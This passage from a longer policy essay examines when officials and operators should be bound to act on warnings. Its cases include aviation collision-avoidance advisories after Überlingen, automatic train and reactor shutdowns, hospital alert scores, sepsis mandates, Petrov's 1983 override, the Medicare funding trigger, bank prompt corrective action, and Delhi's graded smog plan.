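That is roughly what happened near Überlingen, in southern Germany, on the night of 1 July 2002. A Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute.

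Fifty seconds before the collision, both crews heard "traffic, traffic". Seven seconds later, a controller in Zurich told the Tupolev to descend, and its crew began to do so. The two aircraft's warning systems then simultaneously instructed the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The Boeing's crew obeyed. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the system's instruction was to climb, and the captain answered, "He is guiding us down." The controller repeated the order to descend and misstated the other aircraft's direction. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

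The controller's instruction came only 43 seconds before the collision. He was alone at two workstations because a colleague had gone to rest, a night-time practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict alert and his main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe had seen the danger about two minutes before the collision but couldn't get through to warn him. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio, but the message overlapped with other transmissions and he didn't notice it.

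The Tupolev's crew had reason to think they should follow the controller, because their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. Yet training objectives circulated in 1997 by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, said that a pilot with conflicting instructions should follow the collision-avoidance system. The BFU found the rules as a whole "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory".

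If the Boeing's crew had also ignored their system and stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below them. It was therefore worse for only one crew to obey than for neither to. This is a strong argument for a uniform rule, even if the system's instructions are no better than the controller's.

### The rule that followed

On 1 October 2002, the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow these advisories whatever the controller said. Japan made the same request after two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided in 2001, according to *Überlingen*, an article on MiGFlug's company blog. The article dates ICAO's rule change to November 2003.

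The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* contains the current European wording, which Britain has kept. Pilots "shall" respond immediately, even if a controller's instruction conflicts with the advisory, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. ICAO gives warnings of a stall, wind shear or ground proximity precedence over TCAS. Controllers must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

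Pilots have a duty to act on a collision-avoidance advisory, with a narrow exception for their expert judgment. ICAO's procedures leave the captain full authority to choose the best way to avoid a collision, but suspecting a false alarm is a poor reason to use that authority. Pilots usually can't check an advisory in the time they have, and the aircraft they can see may not be the one that triggered it.

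### How often pilots comply

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), safety specialists at the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, used a year of radar records to check compliance. Their paper, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, covers 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. By a strict measure, pilots had responded correctly to only 38 percent of them after eight seconds.

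The strict measure is somewhat unfair. A pilot has five seconds to react, and a level aircraft then needs about three more to reach the required 1,500 feet a minute. An aircraft that is already going the wrong way needs longer. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore used a second measure, which asks whether the pilot has done as much as the aircraft could manage:

achievable climb rate after 8 seconds = rate at the start + (3 × 483) − 300 feet a minute

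The 483 is the expected change in climb rate each second, and the 300 allows for errors in the radar data. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet a minute when the instruction to climb arrives counts as compliant if it has slowed its descent to about 350 feet a minute. By this measure, 55 percent of responses were correct after eight seconds. In another 31 percent, the pilots moved the right way but too gently.

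Compliance was worse for instructions to climb or descend, with full compliance never exceeding 33 percent by either measure. Under the second measure, about 5 percent of those responses went in the opposite direction. Radar updates about every four seconds, so the timing is imprecise, and the study didn't examine why pilots failed to comply. Even so, pilots often responded weakly or late despite a clear legal duty and the risk to their own lives.

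Lack of practice is a plausible reason. The radar data cover more than nine million flight hours and 1,256 first advisories, about one every 7,200 hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one roughly every nine years. Switzerland's regulator, FOCA, reports in *Resolution advisories* (2025) that they have been more frequent there since 2022, but they are still rare. European rules require airlines to train crews for them, yet in the *TCAS RA Survey*, about 5 percent of pilots involved in an advisory that a crew did not follow reported no such training in the previous five years.

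Airlines can measure each response from flight recordings and give the crew feedback. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add the second compliance measure to its shared data system in 2025. Some newer aircraft avoid the problem by letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre.

Obeying every manoeuvre instruction would not have prevented the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an army helicopter in Washington, which killed 67 people. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* reports that the airliner's collision-avoidance system worked as designed. The system doesn't issue manoeuvre instructions close to the ground, where a false one could be dangerous, so the pilots never received one. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* says investigators thought newer systems could have significantly reduced the risk.

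### Trains that brake by themselves

When a warning leaves only a few seconds, engineers can make the first response automatic. An earthquake sends out a fast, weak wave and a slower, destructive one. If they travel at 6 and 3.5 kilometres a second, they reach a railway 100 kilometres away after about 17 and 29 seconds. A sensor near the source can add a few seconds of warning, because its signal travels far faster than either wave.

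On Japan's high-speed lines, a strong enough earthquake reading cuts the power to the track, which makes the trains brake. During the March 2011 earthquake, a sensor on the coast set off the brakes before the worst shaking reached the line. No passenger train on the Tohoku high-speed line derailed, although an empty train on a test run did. In the 2004 Niigata earthquake, the source was so close to the track that there was almost no warning time, and a train derailed at about 200 kilometres an hour, though nobody on board died.

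BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail network, began braking trains automatically in response to earthquake alerts in 2012. Its computers slow trains to about 26 miles an hour, which makes a derailment less likely and less dangerous.

In January 2018, Japan's weather agency issued a false alarm after mistaking two small earthquakes far apart for a single large one. The alert briefly halted some trains in Tokyo, delaying passengers by a few minutes. Under the cost-loss rule, such a minor disruption is worth accepting even when an earthquake is unlikely. The trains stop automatically, but people decide when to restart them, after checking the track. This division makes sense because trains can be stopped safely in a hurry but not restarted that way.

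### Reactor shutdown

A nuclear reactor also shuts itself down when a reading such as pressure or temperature crosses a set limit, inserting control rods that stop the chain reaction. An unnecessary shutdown is more expensive than a delayed train. A 1,000-megawatt plant that stays off for a day loses 24,000 megawatt-hours of electricity, worth about $1 million at $40 per megawatt-hour.

Designers limit false alarms by using several sensors and requiring some of them to agree. Suppose a reactor has four, each with a 1 percent chance of wrongly reading high. If any one could shut the reactor down, the chance of a false shutdown would be about 4 percent. If two must agree, it falls to about 0.06 percent. If each sensor also has a 1 percent chance of missing a real fault, the system would miss the fault only when at least three sensors did, which happens about four times in a million.

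These figures assume that the sensors fail independently. A government could likewise require two flood models to agree before an evacuation, but if both rely on the same rainfall forecast, they would often be wrong together.

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after an automatic shutdown, so it still needs cooling. At Fukushima in 2011, the three running reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and all three melted down.

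An expert override made the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania much worse. The reactor shut down automatically, and the emergency pumps later started by themselves. Operators misread the instruments as evidence that the machine was wrong and the system held too much water. They cut back the flow, and part of the core melted.

A US federal rule nevertheless lets nuclear plant staff depart from their licence conditions in an emergency if they must act at once to protect the public and can see no adequate action within the rules. A senior licensed operator must approve the departure first. These conditions make the exception much narrower than a general right to disagree.

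### Early-warning scores on hospital wards

Hospital alarms give staff more time to respond and leave more to their judgment. British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score, which the Royal College of Physicians revised in 2017. A nurse measures breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, alertness and temperature, and scores each from 0 to 3, adding 2 points to the total if the patient needs extra oxygen. A patient with a breathing rate of 22, an oxygen level of 94 percent, a pulse of 112, a temperature of 38.5°C and otherwise normal readings scores 6.

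Under the guidance, a nurse should inform the medical team immediately if the score is 5 or 6 and check the patient at least hourly. At 7 or more, an emergency team should assess the patient, and monitoring should be continuous. The score determines who comes and how soon, but the doctor still decides on the treatment, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit rather than an unnecessary operation.

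Hospital staff don't always call an emergency team when the rules require it. The MERIT trial, which Hillman and colleagues published in 2005, randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals either to introduce emergency teams with set criteria for calling them or to carry on as before. It found no significant difference in the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions. Staff called the team for only 30 percent of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care.

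Later schemes did better when someone made sure that staff responded. Kaiser Permanente, an American health group, uses a statistical model to warn of deterioration up to 12 hours ahead. Nurses at a remote centre review each alert and contact the ward if it seems sound, which spares ward staff many of the false alarms. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar and colleagues, 2020) examined the system's introduction at 19 hospitals. Patients who reached the alert level were 16 percent less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients before the system went live. Hospitals joined at different times but not at random, so other improvements may explain part of the difference.

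*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi et al., 2024) reports a similar benefit from sepsis alerts in a randomised trial. Researchers switched on the alerts in random order across 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15 percent lower with the alerts on.

### New York's sepsis rules

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection, and it can kill within days. In 2012, Rory Staunton, a 12-year-old New Yorker, died of it after an emergency department sent him home. The next year, New York State required every acute hospital to adopt a protocol for recognising and treating sepsis, train its staff and report its results to the state.

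For most adults, the protocols called for blood cultures, a blood lactate test and antibiotics within three hours, with further treatment within six hours for the sickest. Some evidence supports the three-hour deadline. *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (Seymour et al., 2017) examined 49,331 patients at 149 New York hospitals and found that each extra hour taken to complete the three-hour steps was associated with 4 percent higher odds of death. The delay may not explain all of that increase, because sicker or harder-to-diagnose patients may have waited longer.

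*Association Between State-Mandated Protocolized Sepsis Care and In-hospital Mortality Among Adults With Sepsis* (Kahn and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence on the mandate itself. It compared New York with four states that had no such mandate (Florida, Maryland, Massachusetts and New Jersey), using records of about a million admissions to 509 hospitals from 2011 to 2015. The comparison was needed because sepsis deaths were falling everywhere.

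| | Died in hospital within 30 days, before the rules | After the rules | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 26.3% | 22.0% | 4.3 points |
| Comparison states | 22.0% | 19.1% | 2.9 points |

New York's death rate fell by 4.3 points, but death rates also fell elsewhere, leaving a difference of 1.4 points. Kahn and colleagues then adjusted for differences between patients and hospitals, and for the trends before the rules. By the tenth quarter after the rules began, New York's death rate was 3.2 points lower than expected relative to the other states, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.0 to 5.4.

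Critics of mandates feared that doctors would overtreat patients who did not have sepsis. The study found no significant change in intensive care admissions. Infections with *C. difficile*, a common result of antibiotic use, fell relative to the other states, but the use of central venous catheters rose.

This is unusually good evidence for a mandate, but it doesn't come from a randomised trial. New York started with a higher death rate, so it had more room to improve. Hospitals under scrutiny may also have begun recording milder cases as sepsis, which would lower the death rate even if no more patients survived.

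The national results are less encouraging. In October 2015, the federal Medicare programme began requiring hospitals to report whether they completed a similar set of steps, known as SEP-1. Rhee and colleagues (2021) examined 117,510 patients with suspected sepsis at 114 hospitals. Lactate testing increased after the measure began, but deaths did not fall. Ford and colleagues (2025) reviewed 17 studies of SEP-1 and found no strong evidence that introducing or complying with it reduced deaths.

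New York required hospitals to write and carry out their own protocols, while SEP-1 mainly required them to report whether they had completed a checklist. This may explain the policies' different results, and so may New York's worse starting point. In either case, officials can comply with the measurable part of a mandate without producing the benefit that justified it.

### Stanislav Petrov and the false missile alarm

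On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. His instructions were to pass the warning up the chain of command, but he reported a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

Petrov later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, that the system was new, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Like the child-welfare screeners who checked a faulty score against the family's records, he had evidence about whether the warning was true.

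The low base rate of attacks also supported his judgement. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given night was 1 in 100,000, and the system gave a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. Even if the system never missed a real attack, an alarm would have had only about a 1 percent chance of being true. Acting on it would have saved very little, because launching Soviet missiles would not have stopped the American ones. The case for a firm promise to retaliate is that it may deter an attack, and retaliating after a false alarm defeats that purpose.

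Petrov could not launch anything, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion, so nobody knows whether he prevented a war. He later said he had been far from certain. His one correct override doesn't show that officers in his position would usually be right, and the operators at Three Mile Island were just as sincere when they wrongly cut back the emergency cooling. But a rule should not let a single sensor system trigger a catastrophic and irreversible action.

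### What a minister lacks

Obeying an alert works best when the action does little harm and is easy to reverse, as when an aircraft climbs or a train brakes. An evacuation only partly meets that standard, because families can go home afterwards but traders don't recover the day's takings, and a frail patient may die on the bus. Early cash payments are easier to defend, because poor families benefit from them even if no flood comes.

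The case for obeying an alert is also stronger when time is short, because a pilot with five seconds can learn almost nothing beyond the data the machine already has. A mayor with three days can telephone the gauge operator and wait for a better forecast, so discretion is more useful to the mayor, who also has more time to misuse it.

Some alarms are easier to test than others. A year of European flights produced more than a thousand collision advisories to study, whereas the Uganda Red Cross had to set its flood trigger from a few years of readings at one gauge. A government that binds itself to a trigger like that knows much less about how often the trigger will be wrong.

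A pilot can also comply directly and without anyone's approval, whereas a mayor depends on bus drivers and police, and a minister may need the treasury's consent to spend money.

Ignoring a true alarm may kill a pilot but may only lose a minister votes. Ministers therefore need a binding rule more than pilots do, but they are also more likely to look for a way around it. Pilots often respond too weakly even when their own lives are at risk, so a legal duty alone will probably not be enough for ministers. Someone also has to check each response afterwards, as airlines can do with flight recordings.

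Hospital wards are a closer model for government than cockpits. When a patient's score is high, a doctor must visit but can decide on the treatment. Similarly, a staged flood protocol requires the cheap first steps but lets the mayor decide whether to evacuate. The patient's score also determines how soon the doctor should come, and a flood protocol could likewise set a deadline for the mayor's decision.

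## Three laws that order governments to act on a warning

Legislatures rarely impose on governments the kind of duty that pilots have, but three laws do. In the United States, the President must propose a law in response to certain forecasts of Medicare's finances, and bank supervisors must restrict a bank that is short of capital. In Delhi, a public commission must limit traffic and building work when the air is bad or is forecast to be. The newest of these rules dates from 2017, so there is a record of whether officials complied with each one.

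### The Medicare funding warning

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for Americans over 65 and some disabled people. Payroll taxes pay for most of its hospital care (Part A). General tax revenue pays about three-quarters of the cost of doctors' services (Part B) and prescription drugs (Part D), and patients' premiums pay most of the rest. When Congress added the drug benefit in 2003, it also created a trigger to stop the programme from drawing too heavily on general revenue.

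Each year, Medicare's trustees project its finances and calculate:

general revenue share = (total spending − dedicated revenue) / total spending

Dedicated revenue is mainly payroll taxes and premiums. The trustees must report whether they expect the share to exceed 45 percent in the current year or any of the next six. If they expect this in two consecutive annual reports, the second counts as a "Medicare funding warning". The President must then send Congress "proposed legislation to respond to such warning" within 15 days of submitting the next budget, unless Congress has already passed a law that removes the excess.

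According to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Trigger* (2022), the trustees issued warnings every year from 2007 to 2013 and again from 2018 to 2021. 2026 was the ninth consecutive year with a warning, according to the Social Security and Medicare Trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026), which brings the total to 16. The President doesn't have to respond to the latest one until after the budget for fiscal 2028. Presidents should have sent a proposal for each of the other 15, but only George W. Bush sent one, in February 2008. AARP's *Medicare Trust Fund Still Faces Shortfall in 7 Years, 2026 Report Says* (2026) cites congressional researchers' finding that no president had submitted a proposal in more than a decade.

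Late or suppressed warnings don't explain this record. The trustees warned in 2007 that the share would exceed 45 percent in fiscal 2013. It did so in 2010, which still left three years to respond. The four current trustees, including the treasury and health secretaries, all serve in the President's administration, and the two seats for public representatives have been empty since 2015. The trustees have still kept issuing the warnings, perhaps because an unanswered warning does the President little harm.

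### The President's objection

The executive branch mainly argues that Congress had no power to impose the duty. Under the Constitution's Recommendations Clause, the President "shall" recommend to Congress "such Measures as he shall judge necessary and expedient". In *Statutory Mandate to Propose Legislation in Response to Medicare Funding Warning* (2016), the Justice Department argued that requiring a president to propose a law he does not consider necessary takes away the judgment that the clause protects. It concluded that presidents may treat the duty as "advisory and non-binding".

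Bush had made the same objection when he signed the law, but sent a bill anyway. Barack Obama also called the duty advisory in his budgets, and stated that other proposals in them would address the warning. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Lingering Effects of the 2018 Trustees Report* says Obama ignored the trigger. That is fair in that he did not send the required bill, but less fair about Medicare's finances, given the proposals in his budgets.

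Lawyers at the Congressional Research Service doubt the objection because they read the clause as guaranteeing the President's right to put proposals to Congress. Congress would infringe that right if it blocked a proposal or dictated its contents, as it arguably did in 1912, when it tried to restrict how President Taft submitted budget requests. A law that requires a proposal but lets the President choose its contents does not infringe the right. This reading fits the drafters' decision to change "may recommend" to "shall" so that Congress could not resent a president for making suggestions. Courts have rarely interpreted the clause, and none has accepted the Justice Department's broadest claim, that any law requiring a recommendation is unconstitutional.

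The researchers seem to have the better argument, but Congress would gain little if courts accepted it. They consider the duty constitutional because the President can put anything in the bill. A president could therefore comply with a one-page bill that changed almost nothing, just as the mayor with a duty to reply could answer a flood forecast with "noted". The 2003 Act does express the "sense of Congress" that the proposal should bring the share back to 45 percent, but that wording is not binding.

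### How Congress avoided its own duty

The 2003 Act also set deadlines for Congress. Party leaders in each chamber must introduce the President's bill within three days of session. Committees must report a Medicare funding bill, either the President's or another, by 30 June. If the House has not voted on a qualifying bill by 30 July, any member who supports one can wait another month and then, with the backing of a fifth of the House, move to force it out of committee. Senators get one such motion a session, although opponents can still filibuster the bill itself.

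Neither chamber has to pass a law, and no spending cut or tax rise takes effect if they don't. A simple majority can also suspend the deadlines. Leaders introduced Bush's bill in both chambers on 25 February 2008. In July the House voted to suspend the special procedure for the rest of that Congress, and in January 2009 it suspended the procedure again for the next two years.

The House has not suspended the procedure since, but no later warning has led to a law either. The committee deadlines apply whether or not the President sends a bill, so the lack of a presidential bill doesn't explain this. In March 2012, Senator Jeff Sessions and Representative Paul Ryan wrote to Obama that the law required a proposal from him. Ryan chaired the House Budget Committee at the time, and its chair certifies which bills would remove the excess, so the House could have started without a proposal from Obama.

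Congress is understandably reluctant, because it can bring the share down only by raising taxes or premiums, or by cutting payments for older people's care. Voters would feel any of these at once, whereas crossing 45 percent harms nobody on the day it happens. A mayor tempted to keep the market open despite a flood warning has the same incentive, but in Congress's case no later disaster reveals whether ignoring the warning was a mistake.

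### Whether the trigger deserved to be obeyed

The case for ignoring the warning is stronger than it looks from the number of missing proposals, because the 45 percent share is a poor guide to what needs fixing. The Congressional Research Service illustrates this with estimates for 2012, when total spending was $585.0 billion and dedicated revenue was $289.3 billion, so the share was 50.5 percent. Congress could have lowered the share to 45 percent in several ways.

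| Change | Amount needed | Effect on general revenue spent |
|---|---|---|
| Raise payroll taxes | $32.5 billion | None |
| Raise Part B premiums | $32.5 billion | Falls by $32.5 billion |
| Cut hospital spending (Part A) | $59.0 billion | None |
| Cut spending on doctors (Part B) | $108.2 billion | Falls by about $81 billion |

Payroll taxes go into a hospital fund that by law cannot pay for doctors or drugs, so raising them would satisfy the formula without saving any general revenue. Cutting Part B would save the most but require by far the largest change, partly because premiums fall along with spending. A president looking for the easiest way to comply would have chosen a measure that missed the purpose of the law.

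Critics also object that the share rises when treatment moves from hospitals to doctors' offices, which may be better for patients and cheaper overall. A president who set the warning aside for that reason, and explained why, would be making an expert override. The Justice Department's defence instead rests on the President's powers, so it would apply even if the measure were perfect.

The warnings stopped from 2014 to 2017, partly because the trustees expected the Affordable Care Act of 2010 to raise tax income and lower spending. Congress had passed that law mainly to extend health coverage, so the indicator improved for a few years without Congress following the procedure that the trigger was meant to start.

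### Prompt corrective action for banks

A bank's capital is the value of its assets minus what it owes. Losses reduce capital first, so the bank can still repay its depositors as long as some capital remains. If losses exceed its capital, the government's deposit insurance fund has to cover the shortfall on insured accounts.

During the 1980s, supervisors let many weak American banks and savings institutions stay open while their losses grew. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, says in *Deposit Insurance* (2007) that Congress responded with rules to correct weaknesses in supervision. Under *12 U.S.C. § 1831o*, part of a 1991 law, regulators "shall" take "prompt corrective action" to resolve banks' problems at the least possible long-term cost to the deposit insurance fund.

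The rules sort banks into five categories. The table, based on the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), gives the two simplest measures and the main consequences. The leverage ratio is the bank's core capital divided by its assets. The risk-based ratio counts a wider range of capital and gives safe assets, such as government bonds, less weight.

| Category | Risk-based ratio | Leverage ratio | What follows |
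|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | Nothing under these rules |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | No dividends; a plan to restore capital within 45 days; limits on growth, takeovers and new branches |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | The same, with further steps that can include a forced sale of shares and caps on the interest it pays |
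| Critically undercapitalized | Not used | Tangible equity at 2% of assets or less | The same, with bans on some transactions and excessive pay; often closure or sale |

Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets and owes $95 million, so its capital is $5 million and its leverage ratio is 5 percent. If $1.5 million of its loans go bad, the ratio falls to about 3.6 percent, and the bank must stop paying dividends and write a plan. If the losses reach $3.2 million, the ratio falls below 2 percent and the bank probably faces closure. The idea is to close it before its remaining capital, $1.8 million on paper, runs out.

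The law gives supervisors less discretion as a bank gets weaker. When a bank is significantly undercapitalized, they have some choice among the extra steps to take. Once it is critically undercapitalized, they must put it into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days, or document why another course would serve the deposit insurance fund better. This rule is close to a default action that supervisors can override if they record their reasons.

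### Why the steps came too late

The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the first severe test. More than 300 insured institutions failed over the next four years, costing the fund almost $60 billion. In *Bank Regulation* (2011), GAO found that supervisors had used prompt corrective action ten times as much as before. Yet every bank that went through the process for low capital and then failed caused the fund a loss. Those losses were about the same, as a share of assets, as losses at failed banks that never went through the process.

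GAO explained that capital is a late indicator. A bank's loans and earnings usually deteriorate well before it records enough losses to reduce its capital. By the time the capital ratio crosses the trigger, the supervisor may be unable to save the bank.

The comparison covers only banks that failed, so it can't show how many recovered because supervisors made them raise capital or stop paying dividends. Regulators told GAO that the rules encouraged banks to build up capital and made closures more orderly. The finding is still damaging, because Congress intended the process to limit losses at banks that were going to fail.

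Regulators had earlier warnings and the power to act on them. More than 80 percent of the failed banks had been on a regulator's watch list, on average for more than a year. In many cases the regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or hit the capital trigger. The law required them to act on capital but left action on everything else to their discretion, which they used inconsistently.

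GAO tested other indicators, including the quality of a bank's loans and how much cash it could raise quickly, and found that they helped predict failure. It recommended that regulators "consider" adding such triggers. The regulators set up a working group, but it led to no such trigger, and in June 2015 they were still weighing the pros and cons. GAO recorded the recommendation as implemented because the regulators had considered it. The regulators did raise the capital ratios in 2013, which makes the existing trigger fire somewhat earlier.

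### The bank failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed within days of each other in March 2023. Both had strong capital measures in 2022, according to GAO's *After 2023 Bank Failures, Here's Our Roadmap for Improving Bank Oversight*. Rising interest rates had cut the market value of Silicon Valley Bank's bonds, but its capital ratios still looked healthy, partly because the rules let it leave most of that loss out of its regulatory capital. Depositors noticed the loss and withdrew their money. Prompt corrective action did not prevent either failure because neither bank met its trigger in time.

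Their supervisors had known of problems since 2018. GAO's *Bank Supervision*, published in November 2024, describes how supervisors are supposed to escalate such concerns. An examiner first tells the bank in writing what to fix. If the bank doesn't fix it, the supervisor can take informal action by seeking a written commitment, and then formal action such as a cease-and-desist order or a fine. The Federal Reserve began an informal action against Silicon Valley Bank in July 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed eight months later.

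GAO compared the three federal regulators by examining a sample of 60 banks and interviewing 109 examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, generally followed its own procedures. It aims to present an enforcement action within 180 days of starting the examination that found the problem. Its staff discuss each case together and record disagreements. It also rotates the staff who supervise large banks so that they don't grow too close to the banks.

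The Federal Reserve had no deadline for complex actions. It had only guidance, not binding regulation, on how the state-chartered banks it supervises should be governed, and under its own rules it cannot punish a bank for departing from guidance. Officials replied, correctly, that they could act against any "unsafe or unsound" practice, but they had not done so in time at Silicon Valley Bank. At the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervised Signature, some examiners complained that managers changed their conclusions without consulting them.

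A tighter rule could fix some of these weaknesses in the steps between warning and action. In August 2023 the FDIC told its examiners to consider escalating any serious matter that a bank had left uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle. *Delay in taking early action against failed banks in 23* (regreport.info, 2024) reports that FDIC officials later said they would expect examiners to "require, instead of consider" escalation. That turns the examiners' power to escalate into something close to a duty, although the deadline falls only once in each cycle.

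### The argument over an earlier bank trigger

Congress had already ordered an earlier trigger in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required the Federal Reserve to write rules that would bind it to intervene at large financial companies on the basis of forward-looking measures as well as capital. The rules were due by January 2012. The Federal Reserve published a proposal that month but never completed it, and nobody made it finish. Officials told GAO that other regulations now cover much of the same ground and that finishing the rules had not been a priority.

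The officials also had substantive objections. A bank holds cash and easily sold assets so that it can pay depositors in a crisis. If a fall in those assets brought penalties, the bank might hoard them in a crisis, when it should be spending them. If a trigger were based on market prices, a trader who would profit from the penalty could push the price towards the trigger. Unlike a river with a flood threshold, banks and traders can react to the rule.

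False alarms matter here too, because a watch list can include most of the banks that fail and still consist mostly of banks that survive. Suppose 300 banks fail, 240 of them from a watch list of 1,000. A rule that closed every listed bank would close 760 that would have survived. Requiring each listed bank to agree to a written plan would be much easier to justify, because a plan costs little compared with a failure.

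That suggests imposing the duty in stages. The law could require mild steps by a deadline when early indicators appear, such as weak loans or repeated warnings from examiners, and still base closure on capital. GAO has asked Congress to require early action based on indicators other than capital, but Congress had not done so by August 2024. Capital is also less objective than a ratio suggests. In 2008, a regulator let the failing lender IndyMac backdate a capital injection.

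### Delhi's smog plan

Delhi's winter smog comes from traffic, construction dust, industry and crop fires in neighbouring states, and it builds up when the air is cold and still. India's government adopted the Graded Response Action Plan in January 2017 after litigation in the Supreme Court. The plan ties restrictions to the Air Quality Index, an official scale that combines measurements of several pollutants into one number, with higher numbers for dirtier air. A statutory body, the Commission for Air Quality Management, decides when each stage of the plan begins.

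Mufti (2026), in *GRAP-3 curbs imposed across Delhi-NCR*, gives the range of the index for each stage.

| Stage | Index |
|---|---|
| I | 201–300 |
| II | 301–400 |
| III | 401–450 |
| IV | Above 450 |

Stage III bans non-essential construction and demolition across the region, except for some public projects. It also restricts older petrol and diesel cars in Delhi and several nearby districts, and limits the use of diesel generators. At Stage IV, the commission also bars most trucks from entering the city.

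The daily index averages the previous 24 hours and can lag behind current air quality, so the commission also uses forecasts from a government weather institute in Pune. The stages have fixed thresholds, but there is no published standard for how confident the forecasters must be before the commission acts early. The commission therefore has some discretion over timing, and the dispute in November 2024 was about how it had used that discretion.

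### The Supreme Court takes control

The index passed 400 on 13 November 2024, but Stage III didn't take effect until the 15th. The index passed 450 on the evening of the 17th, and Stage IV began on the morning of the 18th. That day the Supreme Court rebuked the commission for waiting to see whether the air would improve. The judges held that it should have begun the restrictions as soon as it expected the index to cross the threshold. They also ordered it to keep Stage IV in force until the court allowed otherwise, even if the index fell below 450.

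The first part of the ruling brought a power to act on forecasts much closer to a duty. The second worked like VioGén's one-way override, since the commission could tighten the restrictions but not relax them.

The judges then sent 13 lawyers to the city's entry points to see whether police were stopping trucks. The lawyers reported that checks were poor or absent at many of the entry points. On 25 November the court found serious lapses and told the commission to take action against the officials responsible. The commission had complied with the plan on paper by issuing its order, but without the lawyers' visits the court would have had only the authorities' word that anyone was enforcing it.

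Keeping the restrictions in force also hurt building workers. By the time the court allowed the commission to return to Stage II, on 5 December, the index had been below 300 for several days and they had been without work for more than two weeks. The court had ordered state governments to compensate them, but Delhi had so far paid about 90,000 workers only 2,000 of the 8,000 rupees each was due. A commission free to use its judgment might have lifted the construction ban sooner, though the judges had reason to fear that it would have done so too early.

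When the court relaxed the restrictions, it told the commission to bring back Stage III if the index passed 350 and Stage IV if it passed 400. In November 2025, after further hearings, the commission tightened the plan by moving some measures to an earlier stage. For example, staggered hours for government offices moved from Stage III to Stage II, and the option of keeping half of office staff at home moved from Stage IV to Stage III. This in effect lowers the trigger for those measures alone, without bringing forward the costly ban on construction.

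### The start of the 2026 smog season

Mufti reports that the commission began Stage I on 21 October 2026, with the index at 244. The index passed 300 on 28 October and reached 344 the next day, which is within the range for Stage II. The commission didn't start Stage II until 2 November, after the index had dropped to 117 and climbed back to 324.

On 6 November, two days before the festival of Diwali, the commission began Stage III with the index at 382, below the plan's threshold of 401 but above the 350 that the court had set in 2024. At least 26 monitoring stations were already above 400, and the Pune forecasters expected the city's index to be in the severe range from the 7th to the 9th. Fireworks usually make the air worse at Diwali, so the forecast was easy to believe. The commission acted about a day before the predicted harm, whereas in 2024 it had acted two days after the index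 crossed the threshold.

One early response doesn't prove that the court changed the commission's habits, particularly since the commission had imposed Stage II five days after the index first reached that stage's range. The late October delay is harder to condemn than the one in 2024. If the commission had imposed Stage II on the 28th, it would have been restricting people on the 31st, when the air was unusually clean for the season. Waiting avoided that, but people breathed very poor air for at least two days without the extra measures.

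### Whether the restrictions clean the air

Delhi's move from Stage I to Stage III in 16 days is by itself weak evidence that the plan doesn't work, though it has raised doubts. The commission imposes restrictions when the air is getting worse, so comparing the days before and after will tend to make the restrictions look useless or even harmful. Officials can also make the opposite mistake and credit the restrictions when the wind picks up and clears the smog.

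The figures for late October show how much the weather matters. The index fell from 344 to 117 in two days while only Stage I was in force, then nearly trebled in the next two. No traffic or construction rule could plausibly have caused swings that large. To measure the plan's effect, researchers would have to compare days with similar weather but different restrictions, or Delhi with places that had similar weather but no restrictions.

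The best evidence on a related measure comes from 2016, when Delhi twice allowed private cars on the road only on alternate days, based on their number plates. Economists led by Michael Greenstone compared Delhi with nearby cities and found that fine-particle pollution fell by about 15 percent during the restricted hours in January but did not fall measurably in April. A similar reduction would help people with weak lungs, but the air would still be dangerous. The reduction would also depend on enforcement, which the lawyers at the entry points found inadequate.

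Judges can therefore make the commission act on time, but it is much less certain that timely action protects many people. How strict the rule should be depends partly on how much protection it provides. If Stage III reduces pollution only slightly, building workers' lost wages are a stronger reason not to act on a doubtful forecast. It is easier to justify sweeping roads and running extra buses early.

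### Why compliance differed

| | Medicare warning | US bank rules | Delhi's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
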